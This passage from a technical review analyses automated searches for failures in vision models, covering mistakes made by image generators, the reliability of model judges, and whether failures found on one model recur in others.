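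Equal generator errors cancel out when we subtract one error rate from the other, but not when we divide. For example, if the target model's real error rate rises from 1% to 5% and the generator gets 3% of pictures wrong both times, the recorded rates are 4.0% and 7.9%, so a fivefold increase looks like a doubling.

Generators make more mistakes on demanding prompts. *EPIC* (2026) tested FLUX.2-Klein-9B, an open generator, on prompts such as "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin". The generator met 79% of the individual requirements, but only 34% of the pictures met every requirement in their prompt. In *Nucleus-Image* (2026), the generator Qwen-Image scores 0.99 out of 1 for drawing a single object and 0.77 for giving each object its own attribute. *FineGRAIN* (2025) reports a similar decline as prompts ask for more objects or longer text. Prompts for testing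 classifiers are usually simpler than these, but the second prompt in a comparison is nearly always longer than the first.

### How often Imagen drew the wrong object

Wiles and colleagues used Imagen to generate pictures for testing ResNet-50. To check the generator, they looked at ten pictures for each of 200 classes. The requested class was missing from 3.95% of the 2,000 pictures. In 1.45% of the 2,000, the object wasn't even in the right family, as when a request for an ocarina (a wind instrument) produced a maraca. The 1.45% matters more because their main search ignored confusions between closely related classes.

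An average like this can't be applied to a single class. Porcupines were the only class that Imagen consistently got wrong. Imagen must have done much better than average on flies, because ResNet-50's recorded rate of serious errors there was only 0.48%, and nearly every wrong picture would have been recorded as a serious error.

The same reasoning is less reassuring for flies on flowers, where the recorded rate was 4.11%. If Imagen had drawn something other than a fly in about 3.6% of those pictures, that would account for the whole increase. Longer prompts can cause an image generator to leave out the main object. When Wiles and colleagues asked for a saltshaker with a lemon slice on its side, one picture showed the lemon but no saltshaker.

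### Things a prompt mentions but does not ask for

Generators also tend to draw whatever a prompt mentions. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests eight generators on 698 prompts that mention something without asking for it to be shown. Some prompts rule the thing out ("no horse anywhere in the scene"). Others place it in a person's thoughts, use it in a comparison or say it is hidden from view. Given "His vest is as green as a cucumber", one generator drew a cucumber on the man's head.

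The generators made this kind of mistake in 41% to 73% of the pictures. These rates are high partly because the team kept only prompts that Google's Gemini had already failed on, except for prompts that rule something out. But the mistake was also common on 397 prompts written by ordinary users, which the team selected by wording alone. Average rates on those prompts were 60% for things ruled out, 51% for thoughts, 28% for comparisons and 80% for hidden things.

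Failure searches often need prompts like these, such as one for a bicycle without a handlebar or one for a closed box whose contents the target model can't see. If the generator draws the handlebar anyway, the search will count the target model's correct description as an error. This is one reason SABRE's human reviewers checked every finished case.

Having a language model rewrite the prompt helped mainly when the new version didn't mention the unwanted object. That works for the cucumber, but a prompt that doesn't mention the handlebar will produce a bicycle that has one.

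### Correct pictures that are not typical

Wiles and colleagues found that 9% of 100 crayfish pictures generated by Imagen showed blue crayfish. In nature, about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue. If a classifier failed on 5% of blue crayfish and 0.5% of all others, blue crayfish would cause half of its errors on Imagen's pictures but only about one error in 1,000 in nature. The weakness would be real, but the search would make it seem much more important than it is.

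Generated pictures can also be too easy, which is probably why ResNet-50 made far fewer errors on Imagen's plain pictures than on ImageNet photographs. In *Dataset Creation for Visual Entailment using Generative AI* (2025), a model trained on real photographs likewise did better on a generated test set than on the original.

Generated pictures are sometimes harder for models than photographs. According to *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), models agreed with people less often about synthetic city scenes than about photographs. The two sets showed different scenes, which may explain part of the gap.

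*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrated the same 100 facts about everyday life in different cultures with real pictures from the web, pictures from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and pictures from its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Vision-language models scored 21.3% lower on the Gemini 2.0 Flash pictures than on the real ones, but only 1.7% lower on the Gemini 2.5 Flash pictures. A search that used the older generator would have counted many errors caused by the pictures as failures of the models.

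Other differences are hard for people to see. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) found that pictures from Nano Banana Pro, a Google generator, had more fine, sharp detail than real ones, and that CLIP's vectors for the two sets formed separate clusters. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a classifier told pictures from four generators apart with 100% accuracy, even after blurring. Target models may also be sensitive to such traces, but neither result shows that the traces cause errors.

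### Newer generators can give less variety

A search that starts from a plain prompt relies on the generator to vary the scene. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025. With each generator, they made 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt. They then trained a ResNet-50 on the pictures and tested it on real photographs. The table shows some of the results.

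| Source of the training pictures | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

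Across the 13 generators, accuracy on photographs ranged from 45.5% to 9.9%. It clearly declined over time, although Lumina 2 was an exception. A classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised nearly all of that generator's other pictures but hardly any photographs. We would expect this if the generator draws each class much the same way every time.

Unrealistic textures also lowered accuracy, so the figures don't measure variety alone. Adamkiewicz and colleagues therefore measured the share of real photographs that had at least one generated picture close by in CLIP's vector space. Classifiers generally did better when this share was higher. The newer generators often put the object in the centre, in front of a plain or blurred background. Prompts based on detailed captions of real photographs increased both the share and accuracy, but barely improved the textures.

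These were training experiments, but they suggest a problem for failure searches. A newer generator follows the prompt more closely, so it draws fewer wrong objects. But given only the word "fly", it may draw thousands of similar flies, so the search may miss any weakness that depends on an unusual pose or background. Writing the variation into the prompts, as PromptAttack does, can compensate for this.

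In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) also conclude that current generators often produce pictures that are too alike. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes some of this to training on human preferences, which rewards a generator for repeating whatever people like best. The resulting pictures can have nearly identical faces and viewpoints.

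### Scenes that generators leave out

ImageNet contains a photograph of a lawnmower falling from the sky. Wiles and colleagues doubt that Imagen would ever draw this when asked only for a lawnmower.

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such gaps systematically. They took 10,000 web pictures with captions and had four older generators draw a new picture from each caption. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a picture's vector down into a few recurring features, then measured 32,000 features in both sets. For each feature, they calculated

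δ = 1 / (1 + exp(a_real − a_generated))

where a_real and a_generated are the feature's average strengths in the real and the generated pictures. A value of 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both. The researchers counted a feature as suppressed if δ was below 0.1 and as exaggerated if it was above 0.9.

The suppressed features included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds were exaggerated. The mismatches tended to be largest for features that were rare in the real pictures. This is especially bad for failure searches because classifiers also tend to fail on things that were rare in their training data, so the generator may be least able to draw the pictures that the target model is most likely to get wrong.

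The method can detect only features that its encoder, DINOv2, represents, and 10,000 pictures contain few examples of the rarest features. The study also found that a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with preference training matched the real pictures more closely than the version without it, which complicates the case against such training. But this comparison paired each generated picture with the real one that had supplied its caption, so it doesn't measure how much pictures from a single prompt vary.

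### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | Wrong pictures | Untypical pictures | Missing scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by a model | Removes many | Little effect | May remove more scenes |
| Human checks | Remove most | Remove only obvious cases | No effect |
| Real photographs | Remove the generator's mistakes | Remove the generator's bias | Help if such photographs exist |
| Several generators | Expose mistakes that only one makes | Expose habits that only one has | Fill gaps that only some have |
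| Rendering | Removes nearly all | Corrects frequencies, but not realism | Adds only scenes someone has modelled |

Suppose a filter catches 90% of the wrong pictures and rejects 5% of the correct ones. In the example of 1,000 pictures, this would leave three false failures and about nine real ones. But a filter with the same weaknesses as the target model will reject the correct pictures that the target model misreads. If it rejects 80% of those, two real failures remain alongside the three false ones, so most of the recorded failures are false again.

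Some filters also favour the generator's mistakes. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of pictures made by the same generator from the same prompt, where only one picture showed the unwanted object. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a picture fits its prompt, and two other common measures scored the picture with the object higher in about two-thirds of the pairs. *SANEval* (2026) found almost no correlation between two older automatic checkers and human ratings. In *GenEval 2* (2025), Kamath, Chang and colleagues argue that a fixed checker becomes less reliable as generators improve.

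People have less to check if they look only at the recorded failures, which number 40 of the 1,000 pictures in the example and only 20 in the case of flies mistaken for bees. Checking a random sample gives much weaker protection. If a person finds no faults in 100 pictures, the true fault rate could still be 3%, or 30 of the 1,000, which is enough to make three-quarters of the 40 failures false. When Tan and colleagues had people check 500 of their 4,916 pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reviewers rejected 27, so the full set probably contains about 265 faulty pictures.

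Real photographs are the most informative control. Wiles and colleagues searched the web for photographs matching their 36 further failure descriptions and tested five newly trained ResNet-50s on up to 100 results for each. Six of the failures recurred, but with smaller relative increases in error. Snow made the classifiers 3.7 times as likely to mistake a jeep for a snowplow, compared with 59 times on generated pictures. The increase was smaller mostly because the error was already common on ordinary photographs of jeeps.

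The classifiers never made the other 30 errors on the photographs. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs, which is plausible for errors that occur about 1% of the time. But a shortage of photographs can't explain the result for white envelopes with a red dot, which ResNet-50 had mistaken for ping-pong balls in 75% of generated pictures. Either the web search returned different envelopes, or the generated envelopes were unusual.

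Testing with a second generator can show whether a failure depends on peculiarities of the first one's pictures. In pictures from DALL-E 2, an OpenAI generator, ResNet-50 mistook none of 30 plain flies for bees, but it made that mistake with nine of 30 flies on flowers, so peculiarities of Imagen's pictures alone can't explain the pattern. However, ResNet-50 recognised only 18 of DALL-E 2's 30 plain flies, whereas it made serious errors on less than 1% of Imagen's. This difference in baselines is large even allowing for the Imagen test's stricter definition of an error.

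The generators should come from different families. Bohacek and colleagues found that the features Stable Diffusion 1.5 suppressed or exaggerated correlated at 0.82 with those of version 2.1, but only at 0.41 and 0.46 with those of two unrelated generators. Generators from different families will still share some gaps. All four in the study had learned from the same web collection and failed to reproduce the white space on documents.

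A renderer places each object in the scene itself, as in Revelio's driving scenes, so it almost never shows the wrong object, although one object may hide another. It can also show blue crayfish only as often as they occur in nature.

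## How far a model judge can be trusted to confirm failures

An automated search can produce thousands of suspected failures, too many for people to check, so most searches use a vision-language model as the judge. The judge performs a validity check, which tests whether the search's expected answer is still correct for the picture and question, and an answer check, which tests whether the target model's answer is wrong.

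Mistakes in the validity check easily lead to false failures, as wrongly generated pictures do. Suppose an edit meant to change the background of a photograph also turns a red car orange. If the judge still marks "red" as the correct answer, a target model that correctly answers "orange" will appear to have failed.

### Testing each change alone and together

VLTest, the October 2026 tool by Duan and colleagues, comes with an unusually detailed check of its own judge. It starts with a picture and a text that the target model handles correctly, then makes small edits to the picture and rewords the text. It tests each change alone before combining them. This gives four matched inputs, called cells, which should all have the same correct answer. One example involves a photograph of doughnuts:

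| Picture | Question | Target model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | What color are the donuts? | Brown |
| Shading changed | What color are the donuts? | Brown |
| Unedited | Which color do these donuts have? | Brown |
| Shading changed | Which color do these donuts have? | Yellow |

The judge is Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model from a different family than any of the target models. Before receiving the target model's answer, the judge checks whether the case is valid, using the original picture and question with the known answer, "brown". If the new shading made the doughnuts look yellow, "yellow" would be correct and the judge should reject the case.

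VLTest reports a joint failure only if the correct answer stays the same in all the altered cells and the target model gets each single change right but the combination wrong. Testing only the combination could not show whether the shading, the wording or both caused the error.

Even with all four cells, the two changes may simply add up. Let m be the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, so that a negative m means the wrong answer wins. If the changes act independently, then

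m(both) = m(picture changed) + m(text changed) − m(neither)

If m starts at 3 and either change alone lowers it to 1, the predicted value with both changes is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, which counts as a failure. This sum predicted 83.5% of the joint failures for which the team could calculate it, so most of those failures did not require any extra difficulty from combining the changes.

Seeing the target model's answer could bias the judge, which is a good reason to hide it during the validity check. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that relied too heavily on the answer they were judging and gave high scores to fluent replies with miscounted objects or wrong colours. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 judges and found that many neglected either the picture or the text. Duan and colleagues' judge does see the known answer, and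 they acknowledge that this may also make it too ready to accept an altered input as unchanged.

### What VLTest's percentages measure

The main experiment used four older target models, including BLIP and PaliGemma. VLTest produced 148,314 candidate failures, and the judge confirmed 81.7% of them. That percentage doesn't measure the judge's accuracy, since a judge that approved every candidate would confirm 100%.

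The validity check ruled out 92% of the 27,079 candidates that the judge did not confirm, usually because the correct answer had changed. In the other 8%, the tested model's answer turned out to be correct, for example because it was a synonym. The imbalance arises partly because two of the three tasks had only two possible answers, so a different answer had to be wrong if the correct one hadn't changed.

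The search also concentrates bad inputs. It selects inputs on which the target model departs from the expected answer, and an accurate model does so whenever that answer is no longer correct. VLTest filters its changes before testing them, and the judge found that about 7% of the remaining reworded texts had a different correct answer. But among the candidates the search selected, the judge rejected 13% to 23% of those in which only the text had changed.

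To measure precision, Duan and colleagues had nine graduate students label samples of the confirmed failures. The students didn't know the judge's verdicts, and they worked out the correct answer before seeing the target model's answer. They agreed that 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures were real, depending on the task and on whether the failure was a joint one. The samples were small. For joint failures on statements about pairs of pictures, measured precision was 89.5%, but the true value could be anywhere from 75% to 97%.

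The judge rejected 22.5% of the 110,152 joint candidates. It rejected 19.7% because of a problem with the combined input or the target model's answer to it, and the other 2.8% because of the single-change cells. In 8.3% of the joint candidates, the two changes altered the correct answer only when combined, so the judge could not have caught the problem by checking each change separately.

Precision doesn't show how many real failures the judge dismissed. The students therefore also labelled 200 rejected joint candidates, and they agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections, depending on the task and the reason. This allows a rough estimate of the share of real failures that the judge kept:

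share kept = pA / (pA + qR)

Here A is the number of candidates the judge accepted (85,390), R is the number it rejected (24,762), and p and q are the shares of accepted and rejected candidates that are real joint failures. If p is 92% and q is 10%, the judge kept about 97% of the real joint failures and raised precision from about 74%, the share of all joint candidates that are real, to 92%.

The estimate covers only part of VLTest's output. The students did not label rejected candidates in which only the picture or only the text had changed. They also labelled failures from only the four older models, although VLTest later tested general-purpose models such as Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

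Some real failures never reach the judge. VLTest treats an answer as suspicious only if it differs from the original correct answer. If an edit turns the doughnuts yellow and the target model still answers "brown", the model is wrong but VLTest doesn't record a candidate. The models tested on MissingBench-Verified often made this kind of error by reporting parts that an editor had removed.

### Which mistakes judges overlook

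*FineGRAIN*, from December 2025, measures a skill the validity check depends on: noticing that a picture doesn't match its description. The team wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of error and ran them through five image generators. People labelled whether each picture contained the error. A vision-language model then answered a question about the picture, such as how many dogs it showed, and the language model Llama 3 compared the answer with the prompt.

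Molmo-72B judged 76.5% of the pictures correctly, InternVL3-78B 75.5% and Pixtral-124B 74.2%. Averaged over the five generators, people found errors in about two-thirds of the pictures, so a judge that called every picture wrong would score about 67% on the same mix, only about 7 to 10 points lower than these models. On prompts that some generators got right and others got wrong, the full system agreed with people 67.4% of the time.

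The results varied greatly by type of error. The system disagreed with people on more than half of the pictures in the "surreal" category, though people may disagree with each other about what counts as surreal. The judges often overlooked distorted human bodies and sometimes explained a distortion as an optical illusion.

The system came closest to human performance on object counts and long passages of text. But people found no correct pictures in either category, so a judge that always answered "wrong" would have had a perfect score. The result doesn't show that the system can recognise a correct count, and a judge that can't would reject good test pictures.

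The researchers also found that judges did worse on some kinds of error when they saw the original prompt, because they became more likely to confirm that the picture matched it. A search that gives its judge the prompt and asks whether the picture fits may therefore accept more faulty pictures as correct than one that asks a neutral question.

Newer judges still miss many errors. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B on good answers and pictures with one error planted in each, such as a wrong colour or a shadow pointing towards the light. The table shows how often the four judges missed the error.

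| What the judge had to do | Errors missed in written answers | Errors missed in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Score one output | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| Score one output on separate criteria | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Score one output, given a correct version | 15–22% | 22–30% |
| Choose the better of two outputs | 13–23% | 32–36% |
| Choose the better of two on separate criteria | 12–16% | 18–26% |

These rates are for subtle errors, because human reviewers had removed the obvious ones. In pictures, the judges had the most trouble with scenes that broke the laws of physics or common sense. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

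Harmless changes also affected the judges' scores. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored single pictures without separate criteria, its score changed for 54% of pictures with a planted error and 45% of those with a harmless change, so a changed score was only weak evidence of an error.

Judges that compared two pictures missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. When a change was harmless, the judges using separate criteria still preferred the original picture 81% to 89% of the time. This is a serious drawback for a validity check, where the right verdict is often that nothing relevant has changed. Khan and colleagues recommend adding human review or task-specific measures when a task depends on fine visual detail or physical reasoning.

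### When the judge and the target model make the same mistake

A judge that resembles the target model may mark its errors as correct. Suppose a judge answers each question itself and marks the target model wrong if their answers differ. Suppose also that the target model errs on 20 of 100 questions. The judge errs on ten of those 20 and gives the same wrong answer as the target model on six, so it misses six real failures. It also errs on five of the 80 questions that the target model got right, which adds five false failures.

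The search then reports 19 failures, close to the true number, so the overall error rate looks accurate even though the list is missing six real failures, nearly a third of them. If all six come from the same weakness, such as confusing left and right, the search may not discover that weakness.

Language models tend to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. When the team used some of the models as judges, each overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

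Choosing a judge from another company helps only partly, because more accurate models made more similar errors even after the researchers accounted for who built them. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves by marking correct answers wrong. An older judge may therefore report false failures when it tests a newer model.

Using several judges is less helpful than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how far nine judges' errors overlapped on about 1,000 text items. That 2026 study converts the overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

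effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. With n = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the result is about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote can't correct errors that every judge makes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge.

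All of these measurements come from text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested judges on images by having 12 vision-language models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions. The team adjusted the scores for differences in judges' strictness and models' caption quality. Even when the judges also had human-written captions for reference, all 12 favoured their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from related models.

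In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a high score to its own caption even though the caption described something that wasn't in the picture. But a judge may also prefer its own captions for their style, so these results don't show how often judges miss a visual error because they make the same error themselves.

### When a search rewards the judge's mistakes

An adaptive search can make a judge's errors more common. Consider a model that writes questions and earns a reward whenever the judge marks the target model wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it writes two kinds of question:

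| Kind of question | Share at the start | Real failures | False failures | Total rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 30% | 2% | 32% |
| Ambiguous | 5% | 10% | 60% | 70% |

If each round of training multiplies each kind of question's share in proportion to its reward, the odds of an ambiguous question roughly double every round (70 / 32 ≈ 2.2). After four rounds, 55% of questions are ambiguous. The reported failure rate rises from 34% to 53%, but the real failure rate falls from 29% to 19%. A researcher who saw only the reported rate would conclude that the search was improving.

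The closest measurement of this effect in a visual system comes from He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*. They trained one copy of a vision-language model to write questions about pictures and another copy to answer them. The answering model tried each question several times, and its most common answer became the answer key. If c is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the questioner's main reward was

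1 − |2c − 1|

This is highest when c is one half, so the questioner learned to write questions that split the answers. The estimated share of correct answer keys fell from 72% in the first round to 65% in the second and 61% in the third.

The answering model improved over these rounds, so the decline probably came from harder questions. This system rewards uncertainty instead of a judge's verdict, and another model estimated the accuracy of the keys, so the numbers don't apply directly to failure searches. But they show that rewarding difficulty can make an automatic answer key less reliable.

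Jain and colleagues trained their questioner on the verdicts of a Qwen judge, but they compared only the final judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with human judgments. Five people assessed each example. Gemini agreed with them on 80% of 2,000 decisions about whether a question was valid, and on 75% of decisions about whether an answer was wrong.

Gemini rated 83.7% of the questions valid before training and 83.4% after it, which is some evidence against a drift towards invalid questions. The penalty for invalid questions seems to have helped, since only 75.8% were rated valid without it.

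However, Gemini's 80% agreement with people is not very reassuring. If people also considered about 83% of the questions valid, a judge that accepted every question would have agreed with them 83% of the time. Jain and colleagues write that the human study confirms their gains are genuine, but an overall agreement rate can't establish this because the judge may be less reliable on the complicated later questions. Comparing people's labels with the training judge's verdicts at several points during training would test for drift directly.

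VLTest avoids this pressure because its judge reviews candidates only after the search has finished, so its verdicts can't influence which inputs the search tries.

### How to audit a judge

An audit should check a random sample of the failures the judge accepted, to estimate its precision, and a random sample of the cases it rejected, to estimate how many real failures it dismisses. Also sampling answers that the search never flagged would help find errors like the unnoticed yellow doughnuts.

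People who label the samples should not know the judge's verdict or which tool produced each case. They should work out the correct answer from the picture and question before they see the target model's answer, as the students in the VLTest study did. In that study, two people labelled each case independently, and a third settled disagreements.

Audit results should be broken down by type of failure, because a judge with 92% precision overall may be wrong about half of the human anatomy errors it reports. Duan and colleagues sorted a sample of 180 joint failures into five types, such as errors about attributes or positions, but reported the judge's precision by task rather than by type. Kim and colleagues also advise checking each pairing of judge and target model separately. For an adaptive search, the audit should compare results from early and late rounds.

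Checking a judge takes a lot of labelling. If people confirm 36 of 40 sampled failures, the judge's precision could still be anywhere from 76% to 97%. Narrowing the range to about five points either way takes around 140 labels. Covering all 27 of FineGRAIN's error types, with separate samples of accepted and rejected cases, takes about 7,600 labels for each pairing of judge and target model. A team with a smaller budget could audit only the types of failure it plans to fix.

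## Whether failures found on one model recur in others

A confirmed failure still concerns only one target model and one set of pictures. A developer who uses a different model wants to know whether it has the same weakness. Testing this is a form of replication, and what a successful replication shows depends on what the researchers changed. For example, after ResNet-50 mistook flies for bees, researchers could show the same pictures to another classifier, generate new pictures of flies on flowers for it, take pictures from another source, or look for the pattern in another type of system, such as a vision-language model.

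### The same pictures on another classifier

Wiles and colleagues took 12,332 generated pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified and tested them on a second ResNet-50, trained the same way from a different random seed, and on 29 other classifiers. They counted a picture as misclassified if the correct class was not among a model's top three predictions.

| Classifier | Errors on the collected pictures | Errors on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
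|---|---|---|
| First ResNet-50 | 100% | 11% |
| Second ResNet-50 | 78% | 10% |
| ViT-B/32, pretrained on more data | 53% | 8% |
| BiT-M, pretrained on more data | 46% | 9% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on more data | 39% | 5% |

The 12 classifiers pretrained on the larger dataset had error rates from 34% to 63%. Every classifier did far worse on these pictures than on ordinary ones, which means many of the failures recurred.

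Four of the BiT classifiers had counterparts with the same design but without the extra training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of that data. The counterparts got 60% to 66% of the pictures wrong, compared with 39% to 51% for the pretrained versions. Pretraining also reduced errors on ordinary pictures, from 11–13% to 8–11%. The two reductions are similar in relative terms, so the extra data may have improved the classifiers in general without specifically fixing these weaknesses.

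The team also collected 9,536 pictures that a vision transformer had misclassified. A second copy of that transformer got 77% of them wrong, and the two ResNet-50s, which have a very different design, got 77% and 79% wrong. The ResNet-50s make more errors in general, which could hide a tendency of the two transformers to fail on the same pictures.

Some of these shared errors may be faults in the pictures, since collecting only misclassified pictures concentrates the ones that Imagen drew wrongly.

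### Why the model used for selection looks worst

Like Gemini in SABRE, the first ResNet-50 looks worse than it is because its own errors selected the tests. The size of the gap depends on how consistently similar classifiers fail. Let d be the probability that a classifier trained in this way gets a particular picture wrong. If A and B are two such classifiers and their errors on any given picture are independent, then

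P(B wrong | A wrong) = E[d²] / E[d]

where E is the average over all the pictures tried. Suppose 5% of pictures have a d of 80% and the rest have a d of 2%. Each classifier then gets 5.9% of all pictures wrong. On the pictures that A got wrong, A's error rate is 100% by construction and B's is 55%.

The fair baseline for the other classifiers is therefore 78%, the rate for a fresh copy of ResNet-50 that had no part in choosing these pictures. ViT-B/16 made half as many errors on them as that copy did.

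Selection also distorts measures of how alike two models are. Wiles and colleagues combined both collections and calculated

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of pictures that two classifiers both get right or both get wrong, and expected agreement is the share their accuracies alone would produce. The second ResNet-50 scored 38% to 41% with six other ResNets, but the first scored 18% to 22% with the same six, even though both had the same design and training.

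VLTest has a related problem because it starts from inputs that the target model answers correctly, so each model gets a different set of tests. For this reason, Duan and colleagues warn against using its failure rates to rank models.

### The same description with new inputs

New pictures that fit the same description avoid some of this bias. When Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly test on two vision transformers, adding the flower made bee errors 114 times as likely for ViT-B/32 and 13.5 times as likely for ViT-B/8. Even with the flower, ViT-B/32 mistook only about one fly in 4,400 for a bee and ViT-B/8 about one in 37,000, compared with one in 139 for ResNet-50. The description still predicts where errors increase, but a developer using either transformer could reasonably ignore errors this rare.

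Chaudhary and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind in 2026. They took the ten worst sets of concepts that Revelio's Thompson sampling had found for Gemini 3 Flash with medium thinking. For each set they made 20 new pictures and showed them to four other models.

| Model | Driving, random sets | Driving, Gemini's worst sets | Indoors, random sets | Indoors, Gemini's worst sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
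| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.5% | 96.0% | 1.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1% | 76.0% | 0.7% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.8% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 17.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 37.7% | 84.0% | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 88.0% | 2.2% | 28.0% |

The 75.0% above for Gemini comes from retesting its ten worst sets. The paper's transfer table instead gives 7.8% in the last column, which matches the average over Gemini's whole search and makes the indoor failures look worse in other models than in Gemini. Qwen's random baseline for driving is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 41.5% elsewhere.

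The driving failures clearly recur in all four models, but the indoor failures recur much less. The worst indoor sets that beam search, Revelio's simpler method, found for Gemini hardly transferred to the other models, which had error rates of 0% to 2.3% on them.

Every model erred at least 65% of the time on one indoor set, the debatable scene with an upright glass and a standing toddler, here with a closed cabinet. If the answer key is wrong, every model that judges the scene sensibly will be marked wrong, so failure across all models is also a reason to check the key.

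Jain and colleagues compared failure rates on individual skills across three target models. With their smaller questioner, failure rates for recognising traffic signs were 60% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 49% for the 7B version and 41% for Qwen3-VL-8B. For detecting fine differences, the rates were 58%, 44% and 12%, respectively. The researchers call recognising traffic signs universally hard and detecting fine differences model-specific.

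All three models come from the Qwen family, though, so "universally" is too strong a word. The share of valid questions also differed between the models, which suggests that each model received different questions. The universal and model-specific labels depend on the questioner too. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 24% of the smaller questioner's questions about user interfaces and 50% of the larger one's, which moved that skill from the model-specific list to the universal one.

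### The same description with another source of pictures

To see whether Imagen had caused their results, Wiles and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 30 plain pictures and 30 matching the failure description from each of three other sources. They published only the counts, but Fisher's exact test can show which differences are larger than chance would easily produce. With DALL-E 2, nine of the 60 fly pictures led to bee errors, all of them with flowers. If flowers made no difference, the chance of all nine falling in that half would be

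C(30, 9) / C(60, 9) ≈ 0.001

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from n. Doubling this to allow for an equally extreme result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.002.

| Source | Error | Plain | With the flower or net | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Fly as bee | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.002 |
| DALL-E 2 | Crayfish as fence | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion | Failures on flies | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1.0 |
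| Stable Diffusion | Failures on crayfish | 4 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 0.002 |
| Web photographs | Fly as bee | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.49 |
| Web photographs | Crayfish as fence | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |

Each failure therefore has strong support from one other generator. Neither web comparison is convincing alone, but pooling the two would give six errors against none, with a p of about 0.03. With batches this small and no errors on the plain pictures, a single comparison needs six errors to reach p < 0.05. The weak results therefore don't show that the failures are absent from real photographs.

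The size of the effect did not replicate across image generators. ResNet-50 misclassified 30% of DALL-E 2's images of flies on flowers as bees, compared with less than 1% of Imagen's.

Assuming 100 photographs per description, only two of the six failures that recurred in the larger web test are statistically clear. The rate at which robins were mistaken for hummingbirds rose from about 1% to 10% when the birds were flying (p ≈ 0.01), and the error rate on jeeps rose from 6% to 22% in snow (p ≈ 0.002). The scorpion result is the weakest because its baseline error rate of 0.21% amounts to about one error in total across the five classifiers.

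### Image generators that don't use CLIP

MultiMon looked for sentences with different meanings that CLIP's text encoder gives nearly the same embedding. In 2023, Tong and colleagues gave some of its prompts to two image generators with other encoders: DeepFloyd, which uses the text-only encoder T5, and DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary encoder. They report that DeepFloyd failed on 70.8% of the prompts and DALL-E 3 on 69.3%.

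The appendix lists 27 prompts, and one verdict per prompt could not produce either percentage, since 18 failures would be 66.7% and 19 would be 70.4%. The DeepFloyd figure matches 17 failures out of 24, but 69.3% requires at least 75 verdicts, so the team may have judged several pictures per prompt. If about 19 of the 27 prompts failed, the true failure rate for prompts like these could be between 52% and 84%.

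The prompts were also hand-picked, since they came from figures that illustrated failures in the paper's first version. The team gives no failure rate for ordinary prompts on these two generators. In its earlier test on other generators, 20.5% of the baseline pairs failed, or about 11% of single pictures if errors within a pair were independent. The rate near 70% is much higher, so the prompts are certainly difficult, but this doesn't show that they are difficult because of CLIP. At least four of the 27 prompts rule something out, as in "sky without clouds", and Huang and colleagues found in 2026 that newer generators still often draw what a prompt rules out.

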